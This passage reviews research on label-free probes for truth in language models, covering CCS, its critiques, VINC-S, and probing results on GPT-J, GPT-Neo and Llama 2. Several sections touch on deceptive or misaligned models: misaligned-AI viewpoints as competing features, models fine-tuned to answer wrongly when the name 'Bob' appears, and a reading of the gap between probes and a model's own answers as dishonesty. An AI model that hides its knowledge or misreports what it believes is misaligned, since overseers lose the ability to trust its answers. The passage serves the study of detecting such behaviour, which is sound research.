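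Christiano was more worried that the representation would not stay simple, because he saw less reason for a model to represent the truth of sentences simply when they concern things humans don't understand. The main question for him was whether "report the truth" is easier to decode from the model than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss". The same question applies to labelled probes, since a labelled probe that favours simple solutions should also find truth when truth is simple. Christiano therefore saw the absence of labels mostly as a form of validation, since adding labels can only make a method more likely to work, but a method that needs them to perform well is probably overfitting.

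Burns agreed with much of this, but didn't want to rely on simplicity alone. He hoped to combine enough properties of truth that no other feature would have them all. He also expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment.

Christiano and Burns also exchanged rough probabilities, though for slightly different claims. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be the simpler option, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave about 75–80% to the claim that GPT-n would represent truth on superhuman questions as current models do on ordinary ones, or that prompting or modified training could easily make it do so. Most of that probability came from the second possibility. He guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. Neither gave a probability that there would be few truth-like features.

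Christiano was also less impressed than Burns by the experimental results. He reasoned that a model about to output an answer should have a clean feature for that answer somewhere in its activations, so he found it unsurprising that CCS could match zero-shot accuracy. This matters when comparing model sizes because, if larger models answer more accurately, a probe that only predicts the output will also improve with size.

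Christiano estimated that CCS covered about half of the gap between zero-shot answers and the labelled probe. On the averages for the five models other than T0, it covered only about a quarter (4.0 of 16.5 points), and T5 was the only model where it came near half. Christiano did not treat the remaining gap as strong evidence against CCS, because labels may also teach a probe how a dataset defines its task. Burns replied that he had been surprised to match zero-shot accuracy without labels, since he would have expected to need them even to find a feature resembling the model's output.

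### The case for many features

Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, argued that GPT models are good at playing characters, so they should capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints. Burns had discussed three candidate viewpoints: those of a human, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI. Huben thought there could be hundreds, including those of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman banal liberal. These would conflict in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. CCS also made errors on 29% of questions. But Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a "stronger signal" than the other viewpoints, and wanted an experiment to test this.

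Farquhar and colleagues rejected the plan of listing a few candidates for a similar reason. They expected features for many people's beliefs to be useful in predicting internet text. A model would have room for these features, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. In an online discussion of the paper, they added that the simulated agents need not be human. A model might represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong on the point in question, since imagining that one is mistaken is useful for reasoning.

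This is a good argument that large models can produce many people's opinions, but Burns's assumption was about what a model computes consistently, on questions where nobody has mentioned those people. A model could be able to predict Bill Gates's answer without computing it while reading a question about whales. Farquhar and colleagues found probes that matched a character's opinion in models with 11 and 70 billion parameters, but their prompts described the character, and Burns had made an exception for that case. When they tried statements that only implied a political stance, they got inconsistent, inaccurate probes instead of a group's beliefs. Most of the team still gave their original hypothesis a 90–95% probability, and one member gave it 75%.

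A reader of Burns's post tried to show that the number of truth-like features could be extremely large. Suppose a model stores $d$ facts, each on its own axis, with $+1$ for the fact and $-1$ for its negation. Then every direction whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ gives each fact a score of $+1$ or $-1$ and its negation the opposite score. There are $2^d$ such directions, all consistent, but only one is correct for every fact. They all have the same variance, so salience doesn't help to distinguish them. The reader thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real models to store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans don't, and to combine these groups in many ways.

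Someone replied that a model can't have more features than its parameters can encode, and estimated that this limit grows only a little faster than the square of the activation width. The number of directions in the construction grows exponentially with the width, so the two estimates differ enormously. But the reply's estimate covers features a network can compute, which Burns's assumption was about, while the construction's covers directions with low CCS loss, which his search would return.

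Huben pointed out that a competing feature could be a trace of the words "Yes" and "No" rather than a belief. This trace could survive mean subtraction if the model encodes the words with occasional errors. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for "Yes" and $-1$ for "No", but flipped in a fraction $p$ of cases. After subtraction, its value is $2p$ for the unflipped "Yes" texts and $-2p$ for the unflipped "No" texts, so a probe can still separate them. The remaining variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.19 for an error rate of 5% and 0.04 for 1%. If larger models make fewer such errors, this competing feature gets weaker with size. Burns told Huben by email that the method didn't seem to find features like this in practice.

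### What growth in size would have to do

The number of truth-like features and the salience of truth are separate questions, and each side needs a different combination of answers.

| | Truth is the most salient | A competitor is more salient |
|---|---|---|
| **Few truth-like features** | CCS alone finds truth | CCS alone fails, but Burns's list could still work |
| **Many truth-like features** | CCS alone finds truth, as Huben allowed | CCS fails, and the list is too long or too hard to search |

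Burns thought that without extra constraints, CCS would probably have trouble distinguishing truth from human opinion in GPT-n. A falling ceiling share in larger models would therefore not refute him, as long as those models had only a few truth-like features. His plan would fail only if, as models grew, some competing feature became more salient than truth and the number of truth-like features also increased.

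The number of features can affect salience too. Suppose truth has $K$ competitors, and each has an independent chance $q$ of being more salient than truth. Truth is then the most salient with probability $(1-q)^K$. For $q$ = 1%, this is 97% with three competitors, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. With 300 competitors, $q$ would have to fall below about 0.02% for the probability to reach 95%. So a larger model could have a hundred times as many competing features without harming CCS only if truth also became much more prominent relative to each of them.

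This argument assumes that opinions are unrelated to truth, but most people are right about most things. Suppose a model represents 101 equally prominent characters who each answer 60% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. The main direction of variation in the paired differences is then close to a majority vote, which would be right about 98% of the time, so having many features would help. The benefit disappears when the characters share a misconception, so the results should depend on whether the test questions involve common errors.

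Several measurements on one model family could distinguish these possibilities. One could count features by fitting probes from many random starts on questions with no character in the prompt, discarding those with high loss on held-out questions, and grouping the rest by their answers. As the models grow, the number of groups should stay small if Burns is right and rise if Huben is. One could compare salience by fitting labelled probes for truth and for common opinion on questions where the two differ, then checking which direction has more variance at each model size. Burns's confidence test could use a character who knows less than the model. A physician in 1700 had no view on Neptune, which astronomers discovered in 1846, so a feature for his opinions should not favor either answer to a question about it.

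A reader of Burns's post proposed a comparison of this kind. A small model asked what happens when you break a mirror might answer that the glass shatters, while a large one might answer that you get seven years of bad luck. The reader hypothesized that larger models are better both at representing truth and at imitating people. On such questions, a probe trained with labels would then become more accurate as model size increased, while the model's own answers would become less accurate. A label-free probe fitted at each size would track either the truth or what people would say, whichever was more salient.

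## 2023: poor results on decoder-only models, and the search for the cause

CCS had its lowest average accuracy, 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only decoder-only model of the original six. The decoder-only design may make truth hard to find without labels, in which case the good results on T5 and UnifiedQA are a poor guide to later models, most of which are decoder-only. But GPT-J may just have been too small, or the probe badly set up for it, and then larger models or better probes could close the gap.

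In the original experiments, RoBERTa, which is encoder-only, did about as badly (62.1%), which gives some reason to doubt that the decoder-only design alone caused the poor results. The CCS loss wasn't an obvious cause either, because the three label-free methods that Burns and colleagues tried on GPT-J scored within about a point of one another. Unbalanced answers couldn't be the cause, since the original experiments used balanced ones. GPT-J exists in only one size, so researchers varied the loss, the end of the prompt, the layer and the choice of model instead.

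### A second decoder-only model

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested label-free probes on GPT-Neo (an earlier decoder-only model), DeBERTa, and a version of UnifiedQA built on T5-Large. They used five of the original datasets, with 600 examples for training and 400 for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on last-layer activations. "Random" is the average accuracy of ten untrained random directions.

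| Dataset | GPT-Neo: random | GPT-Neo: CCS | GPT-Neo: principal component | GPT-Neo: labelled | UnifiedQA encoder: CCS | UnifiedQA encoder: labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 82.3 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 64.2 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 53.6 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 88.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 54.8 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 95.0 |
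| RTE (inference) | 52.3 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 70.5 |
| Mean | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 | 68.6 | 88.4 |

On average, CCS did no better on GPT-Neo than a random direction, but the reasons differ between datasets. On BoolQ and RTE, even the probe trained on labels stayed below 60%, so GPT-Neo's last layer contained little that any linear method could find. On AG News, the labelled probe reached 95% while CCS was near chance. This failure isn't specific to decoder-only models, since CCS also scored about 53% on AG News with UnifiedQA's encoder and 50% with DeBERTa, where labelled probes reached 94% or more.

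The two remaining datasets, both sets of reviews, account for about 96% of the difference in average CCS accuracy between GPT-Neo and UnifiedQA's encoder. On UnifiedQA, CCS came within about a percentage point of the labelled probe for both datasets. On GPT-Neo, labelled probes reached 82% and 88%, while CCS reached only about 60%. So GPT-Neo encodes a review's sentiment clearly enough for a labelled probe to read it fairly well, but apparently not saliently enough for CCS to find it.

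The directions also varied more from run to run on GPT-Neo. Across 20 CCS probes, their average cosine similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 on the other models. For GPT-Neo on Amazon reviews, it was only 0.30. If one direction had stood out clearly, probes with different random starts should have found more similar directions.

### How good is a random direction?

The random column is relevant to the other models too. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger reported that random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

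Fry and colleagues didn't select easy datasets, and their results support him on the second point. Their random directions averaged between 56% and 73%, depending on the model. But CCS often improved on these averages by much less than 20 points. On DeBERTa, CCS scored 77.4% and random directions averaged 72.9%.

The ceiling share is therefore much lower on three of the four sets of activations when measured from the random average instead of from 50%. For CCS, it falls from 66% to 24% on DeBERTa, from 49% to 20% on UnifiedQA's encoder, and from 20% to slightly below zero on GPT-Neo. On UnifiedQA's decoder it falls only from 80% to 71%. GPT-Neo is still the worst case, but training the probe added only about five points on two of the other three sets.

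### Twenty directions that may be one feature

Roger also tested whether CCS had found a unique direction. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, he fitted twenty CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. It fell least on UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

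He concluded that there were at least 20 truth-like features, and that choosing among their combinations would take at least 20 bits, far more than Burns had planned for. Burns answered that perpendicular directions can sort the questions into the same two groups, and that he cared only about probes that give different answers.

The accuracies support Burns's view here. If two probes are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions, they can disagree on at most 17% of them. A commenter gave a simple example of fully redundant directions. Suppose every number in a vector equals one common signal plus a little independent noise. Each axis is then a good probe, and the axes are all perpendicular, but they all read the same signal.

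In a further experiment, Roger computed the difference between the average activations of true and false texts and removed this single direction from the data. The accuracy of CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But another commenter found the same drop with artificial data in which two independent dimensions each carried information about the label. Removing the difference gives the two groups the same average, which usually leaves a linear classifier little to use, however many features there were. Counting distinct features would require questions on which truth and, say, popular opinion disagree, and these datasets have hardly any.

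### Whether the loss was at fault

CCS looks like a method for estimating probabilities, but Fry and colleagues pointed out that its answers depend on something simpler. The probe answers "Yes" when its averaged prediction exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $p_i^+ > p_i^-$. The sigmoid always increases with its input, and the offset $b$ is the same for both texts, so the condition reduces to

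$$\theta^\top\left(\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right) > 0$$

Only the difference within the pair matters. A probe that outputs 0.90 for the "Yes" text and 0.85 for the "No" text predicts "Yes", even though two contradictory statements cannot both be that probable.

Roger found that CCS often rated both halves of an unseen pair as true, or both as false. Its loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Accuracy could still be high because the better answer usually scored higher. The neat separation in a histogram by Burns and colleagues came from training data. Burns agreed that they should have stated this, but he considered accuracy much more important than loss. He also noted that a label-free method can always train on the questions it needs to answer.

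Fry and colleagues' most striking example is UnifiedQA on BoolQ. Probes on the encoder gave confident outputs but were right only 52.3% of the time, while probes on the decoder were right 97.8% of the time with outputs clustered around 0.5. The decoder figure may be so high because UnifiedQA's training included BoolQ. These results are a problem for Burns's idea of recognising a model's own belief by its confident answers to questions that no human can answer, because a confident CCS output does not necessarily mean that the probe has found anything useful, nor does an output near 0.5 necessarily mean that the model is uncertain.

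To find out what CCS optimises in practice, Fry and colleagues wrote a simpler loss. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two texts of pair $i$ along a direction of unit length. Then

$$L_{\text{MD}} = -(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the average of $(a_i - b_i)^2$, $\sigma_m^2$ is the average of $(a_i + b_i)^2$, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss moves the two texts apart while keeping their midpoint near zero. The midpoint matters because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so two texts that lie far out on the same side get almost the same output. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss picks the first principal component of the differences, as the simplest version of CRC does.

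The values of $\lambda$ that came closest to CCS were all at least 0.9, which suggests that CCS mostly works by keeping the midpoints small. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the CCS directions, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS. Choosing $\lambda$ for accuracy instead raised the average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.6%, but this required labels.

On GPT-Neo, even a $\lambda$ chosen with labels gave only 59.0%. Fry and colleagues tried six variants on this model, including CCS and the principal component, and all averaged between 55% and 59%, compared with 75.8% for the labelled probe. A better loss can help on a single dataset, as the principal component did on IMDB, but none of these losses came close to matching the labelled probe on average.

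Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS works because of its contrast pairs rather than the details of its loss. Their evidence was that different losses did about equally well on the same pairs, but they did not test what happens without pairs. EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J and GPT-Neo, found more direct evidence in its own experiments, where a probe often needed the difference between the two scores of a pair to perform well.

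### A loss with an exact solution

A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere started work in spring 2023 on a successor to CCS, which they wanted to be less variable across runs, datasets and models. They began by explaining why CRC works at all, since nothing obvious connects the direction of greatest variance with truth. For the positions $a$ and $b$ of the two texts along a direction,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

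A direction scores well if the texts vary a lot along it and a high value for "Yes" goes with a low value for "No". The covariance term is a loose version of the consistency rule in CCS.

Their method, VINC-S, gives each part its own weight and adds two more. One is paraphrase invariance, the requirement that rewordings of a statement get about the same score. The other uses labels where some are available. With $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ as averages over the paraphrases of each text, the method looks for the direction $w$ of unit length that maximises

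$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar{a}) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar{b})\right] - \beta V - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{a},\bar{b}) + \delta S$$

Here $V$ is the average variance among paraphrases of the same text, and $S$ measures how far apart the averages of labelled true and false statements are. If $\delta$ is zero, the method uses labels only to choose the sign. If $\beta$ is also zero and $\alpha = \gamma$, the method is CRC on the averaged texts.

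Every term is quadratic in $w$, so the expression equals $w^\top A w$ for a symmetric matrix $A$. At a maximum on the unit sphere, $Aw = \mu w$, so $w$ is an eigenvector of $A$ and the expression equals its eigenvalue $\mu$. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find without random starts. This removes the variation between runs but not the sign ambiguity. Schouten and Bloem later recast CCS itself as an eigenvalue problem.

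The loss of Fry and colleagues fits into the same scheme. Since mean subtraction makes the averages of $a$ and $b$ zero, minimising it is the same as maximising

$$(1-2\lambda)\left[\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)\right] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

With $\lambda$ above 0.9, as in the best imitation of CCS, the weight on variance is strongly negative, whereas VINC-S allows only weights of zero or more. The EleutherAI team had suspected that rewarding variance was unprincipled, but they found that variance mattered and that the negation-consistency term hurt results on average across all layers. On their evidence, CCS emphasizes the wrong things.

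The team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and scored them on harder ones with Bob. With one style of prompt, VINC-S with its best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.611 for CRC and 0.63 for a simple method that uses labels. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

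They suggested that paraphrase invariance might work better in more capable models, presumably because such models recognise more reliably that two wordings mean the same thing. It could then remove features that depend on wording, but not a character's opinion, which also stays the same across paraphrases.

Alex Mallen and Belrose had meanwhile reported better CCS results on autoregressive models, which, like GPT-J, predict each token from the ones before it. Bashkansky and colleagues replicated the improvement. This is compatible with the disappointing VINC-S results, because that test measured whether a probe carries over to harder questions and untruthful contexts. Since the models had not changed in size or design, part of the earlier poor performance came from the method.

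### The last token and the last layer

Small changes to the end of the prompt provide the clearest evidence for a specific cause. Roger added short suffixes after the answer, so that CCS used activations from a token other than the answer. On UnifiedQA this made no difference, whether he used the encoder's last layer or one eight layers earlier. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop did no harm, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse. Probes trained with labels on the same activations were unaffected.

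In this comparison, the ceiling share falls even though the model, its size, the questions and the labelled ceiling stay the same. A few extra words can therefore make truth less salient in GPT-J without making it harder to read from the activations.

Roger tentatively suggests that an encoder's last layer serves a different purpose from GPT-J's. An encoder's last layer gives the decoder information about the whole input, so it should contain many abstract features, such as whether an answer is correct. GPT-J's last layer only has to predict the next token. Correctness may affect what comes after a plain answer, but after "Mark for this question:" the prediction depends on other things. When there was a distracting suffix, CCS did better eight layers before the last, which fits this explanation. Roger couldn't explain why labelled probes still worked at the last layer.

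However, the choice of layer probably doesn't explain GPT-J's original score. Roger found about the same accuracy at both layers when there was no suffix, and Burns and colleagues had found only a very slight advantage for the middle of the network. A more plausible cause is the end-of-text token that they said they added to GPT-J's inputs, because it is also a suffix. Roger doesn't report results for that token, so it could have been harmless, like the full stop, or lowered accuracy as much as the longer phrases did.

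Bashkansky and colleagues looked at two related factors. One was multi-shot context, in which several solved examples come before the question. These examples make it clear to a model trained only to predict text that a correct answer should follow, much as training on question answering does for UnifiedQA. If they made truth more salient in GPT-J, that would suggest the poor results came from training and prompting rather than from the decoder-only design.

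The other was an early-exit baseline, which applies the model's own output layer to a middle layer's activations and checks which answer gets the higher probability. Burns and colleagues had found CCS more accurate in the middle of some networks than at the end. If the early-exit baseline were as accurate as CCS, that advantage would come from the layer and not from the probe. A less accurate baseline would be harder to interpret, because the output layer may not be able to decode the format that middle layers use. Bashkansky and colleagues also used Burns's idea of joining statements with "and" to determine the probe's sign, which made CCS fully label-free.

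### Causes that nobody separated from size

UnifiedQA and GPT-J differ in at least four ways, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of any one difference. The UnifiedQA model in Roger's experiments has 11 billion parameters and an encoder, and was trained on question answering. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and no encoder, and was trained only on next-token prediction. GPT-J also has wider activations, with 4,096 numbers per token compared with 1,024 in UnifiedQA. With the same training questions, wider activations contain more meaningless directions that give CCS a low loss. GPT-J could therefore have had a problem usually associated with larger models, even though it was the smaller of the two.

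Burns recommended more work on T5 and on DeBERTa without fine-tuning, since instruction tuning might affect the results. T5 is therefore the better comparison for GPT-J, and CCS was still ten points more accurate on T5 than on GPT-J. Probes trained with labels were also 6.5 points more accurate on T5, so some of the difference comes from how much a linear probe can read from the activations. Labelled probes might well do better on a larger decoder-only model, particularly on tasks like BoolQ and RTE, where they were close to chance on GPT-Neo.

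Small size alone doesn't prevent CCS from working. Fry and colleagues got 83.1% with CCS on the decoder of the UnifiedQA model built on T5-Large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters. GPT-J is nearly eight times as large and scored more than 20 points lower, although on a different mix of datasets. Training on question answering is probably a large part of the reason, but nobody compared a decoder-only model with and without such training, so the difference in architecture could also be responsible. Each of these studies also used only one size of any decoder-only model, so they can't show whether a larger GPT-J would have had a higher ceiling share, a lower one, or just a higher ceiling.

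## 2023: comparing sizes within the Llama 2 family

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as a family of decoder-only models, with base and chat versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). By October, two groups had looked for truth in the activations of all three sizes. Their results are better evidence about the effect of size than the gap between GPT-J and UnifiedQA, though size still isn't the only thing that changes.

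### What differs between the sizes

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained every model size on the same mix of public data, for 2 trillion tokens, with the same tokenizer and context length. A difference between the 7B and 70B base models therefore can't come from different training texts, or from only one of them having an encoder or practice at question answering.

The models still differ in other ways. According to *Attention Satisfies* (2023), the 7B, 13B and 70B models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so layer 15 is almost halfway through the 7B model but less than a fifth of the way through the 70B one. The larger models also have longer activation vectors. Meta trained the 70B model with half the learning rate of the smaller two and gave it a memory-saving form of attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. All three models were trained on the same number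 of tokens, so the 70B model had about 29 training tokens per parameter and the 7B model had 286.

General ability also rises with size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the three base models scored 45.3%, 54.8% and 68.9%. A trend in probe scores could therefore reflect the larger models' greater knowledge, and a smaller model with better training might know as much. With only three models, one outlier could also create or hide a trend.

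The chat versions are harder to compare because the smaller ones, including the 7B model, were trained partly to imitate the 70B model. Meta generated several answers per prompt with the 70B chat model, kept the ones that a reward model rated highest, and trained the smaller chat models on those answers as well.

### What the main directions of variation separate

For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote statements so simple that the models can very probably distinguish the true ones from the false ones. One dataset contains statements about which countries large cities are in ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), another contains translations of Spanish words, and two more, with 1,980 statements each, contain comparisons of numbers. Other datasets negate statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". For testing, they added three messier collections from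 earlier work.

A model trained to predict text might represent how probable a statement is instead of whether it is true. The negated statements help distinguish the two. On the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the 70B model assigned to the text. On the negated ones, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

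To decide where to read the activations, the researchers used the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and the true statement that Toronto is. They copied activations from the true statement into the false one, one position at a time. Copying the activations around the full stop moved the model's output towards "TRUE". They chose the latest layer where this happened, which was layer 15 in the 13B model.

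They then computed the principal components of single statements, with no pairing. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly in the top two components of the simple datasets. The number comparisons showed the largest differences between sizes:

| Model | Main structure in "larger than" and "smaller than" statements |
|---|---|
| 7B | Clusters by surface wording, such as whether "eighty" appears |
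| 13B | True and false separate, but in opposite directions for the two datasets |
| 70B | True and false separate along one common direction |

Marks and Tegmark explain the 13B result with a second feature that correlates positively with truth on one dataset and negatively on the other. For cities, this feature might be "close association". Both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" mention a closely associated city and country, but only the first is true.

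Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wrote down a model of this kind. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the dataset, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Affirmative statements then separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two axes is

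$$\frac{|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2}{|t_G|^2 + |t_P|^2}$$

This is close to $-1$ when $t_P$ is much longer, 0 when the lengths are equal, and close to $+1$ when $t_G$ is much longer. If the same algebra applies to "larger" and "smaller", the general truth direction $t_G$ was shorter than $t_P$ in the 13B model and longer in the 70B model. That would be a change in salience, because a probe trained with labels could find $t_G$ in either case.

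Two other findings make it doubtful that size alone caused the change. Within the 13B model, the axes for city statements and their negations point in opposite directions in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally align. Comparing two models at one layer each may therefore partly reflect how far each model has processed the sentence by that layer. Bürger and colleagues also found that the number comparisons separated along $t_G$ and not along $t_P$ in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is smaller than the Llama 2 model with the opposite directions, so better training may have the same effect as more parameters.

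### CCS on opposite statements

The contrast pairs of Burns and colleagues differed in the answer at the end. Marks and Tegmark instead paired each city statement with its negation, and each "larger than" statement with the matching "smaller than" one. In the model above, a statement with truth value $\tau$ has a negation with truth value $-\tau$. After mean subtraction, the difference between the two is

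$$(\tau t_G + \tau t_P) - (-\tau t_G + \tau t_P) = 2\tau t_G$$

The reversing feature cancels, however strong it is, so CCS on these pairs could work on negated statements, where a labelled probe fitted only to affirmative statements would fail. Training a labelled probe on both kinds of statement gives some of the same protection, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved accuracy on other datasets.

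The study compared CCS with two labelled methods, logistic regression and mass-mean probing. Mass-mean probing uses the vector from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. On the 7B model, CCS and logistic regression transferred to new datasets better than mass-mean probing, and on the larger models all three did about equally well. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, every method scored above 95% at both 13B and 70B, so CCS had a ceiling share of over 90% even if the labelled ceiling was 100%.

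This result is much better than that of CCS on GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which are also decoder-only models, but the questions, token and layer changed as well as the model. It is also so close to the maximum that the 13B and 70B models could hardly differ.

A further experiment did show a difference between them. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's true-or-false classifications shifted. In the table below, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse. All the test statements were Spanish translations.

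| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
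| Number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The CCS direction learned from number comparisons classified Spanish translations almost perfectly in the 13B model, but moving the activations along it hardly changed the output. In the 70B model the effect was several times larger. The effect of logistic regression grew by almost exactly as much, so the gain isn't specific to label-free methods. Some of the gain may not concern truth, because logistic regression trained to separate probable from improbable text also had more effect at 70B (0.18 and 0.46, compared with 0.05 and 0.08 at 13B). However, truth and probability nearly coincide on these translations.

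### Linear artificial tomography

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tried linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method that doesn't need opposite statements. LAT puts a question and a candidate answer into a template that first asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". It takes the activation at the last token, groups the texts into pairs, and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. The direction it uses is the first principal component of these differences after rescaling. To answer a multiple-choice question, LAT picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction.

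The pairs can be random, but then they do much less than contrast pairs. If $x$ and $x'$ are the activations of two independently drawn texts,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x - x') = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)$$

Apart from the rescaling, the differences within random pairs therefore have the same principal components as single texts, and none of the content cancels out. LAT relies on the template to make truthfulness vary more than anything else.

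Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because finding the principal component requires no labels, though choosing its sign and the layer requires them. They also list logistic regression and the difference between class averages as options for the last step, both of which need labels throughout.

| Method | Labels for fitting the direction | Labels for other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of single statements | None | Statements of known truth, to choose the token and layer |
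| CCS on opposite statements | None, but one statement in each pair must be true and the other false | Choosing the sign; scaling the interventions |
| LAT with a principal component | None | Choosing the sign and the layer |
| Logistic regression, mass-mean | All training statements | Choosing the token and layer |

They applied LAT to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in the version where each question has one correct answer among several choices. The first training set had 50 examples from ARC, a collection of science questions, with 25 more for choosing the sign and layer. The second had five examples generated by the 13B chat model, with five more for choosing the sign and layer. The third had six standard sample questions, each with its correct answer and a false one from the 13B model, and these were used both for training and for choosing the sign and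 layer. Preparing the third set therefore required knowing the right answers, although the principal component was computed without labels showing which answers were correct.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the chat models. "Likelihood" means picking the answer that the model gives the highest probability. "Stated verdict" means asking the model how truthful an answer is and averaging over seven possible replies. The LAT figures are means and standard deviations over 15 trials.

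| Model | Likelihood | Stated verdict | LAT, ARC | LAT, generated examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 1.6 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 0.8 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 ± 3.6 | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models have better internal models of truth. The 70B results support this, but LAT did not improve steadily with size. With all three sets of training texts, it scored 4 to 6 points lower on the 13B model than on the 7B model, then about 16 points higher on the 70B model than on the 13B. The only method that improved with each increase in size was using the model's stated verdict.

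The dip at 13B may partly reflect the choice of layer. With the layer that had the best test score, accuracy on the sample questions rose with size, from 59.8% to 64.2% to 71.0%, but the dip remained for the other two sets. The choice of layer can move one model's score by ten points, which can easily hide or create a difference between two sizes.

TruthfulQA is still a more useful test than most because the popular answer is often wrong, so a direction that only tracked popular belief would do poorly. LAT reached almost 70% on the largest model, while the likelihood scores barely changed with size. Zou and colleagues call the gap between the two dishonesty, but likelihood also depends on how common a phrase is, so a model can give a familiar error a high probability without asserting it.

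Results were more regular on the base models, which had the same pretraining but no chat tuning. From the smallest model to the largest, LAT averaged 59.3%, 68.4% and 76.4% over five question-answering benchmarks, while prompting with the same number of solved examples averaged 56.5%, 62.0% and 67.7%. LAT's advantage grew from about 3 points to 9. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of LAT runs may do much worse than these averages, because with so few examples the first component sometimes captures a superficial feature rather than truth.

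### More salient, or only easier to read?

LAT scores could be rising only because larger models know more answers, which would also raise the accuracy of a probe trained on labels. Zou and colleagues didn't measure that accuracy on TruthfulQA, so their scores can't show whether LAT found a larger share of the information a labelled probe could read. LAT's growing lead over prompting can't show this either, since a labelled probe's lead might have grown just as much.

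The principal components in Marks and Tegmark are better evidence of salience, because they reflect variance rather than accuracy. For the number comparisons, they mainly reflected surface wording at 7B and truth at 13B and 70B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar by dividing the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio peaked clearly for only one of six topics, Spanish translation. Llama-3.1-8B showed clear peaks more generally, so here too the newer model's training seems to matter at least as much as size.

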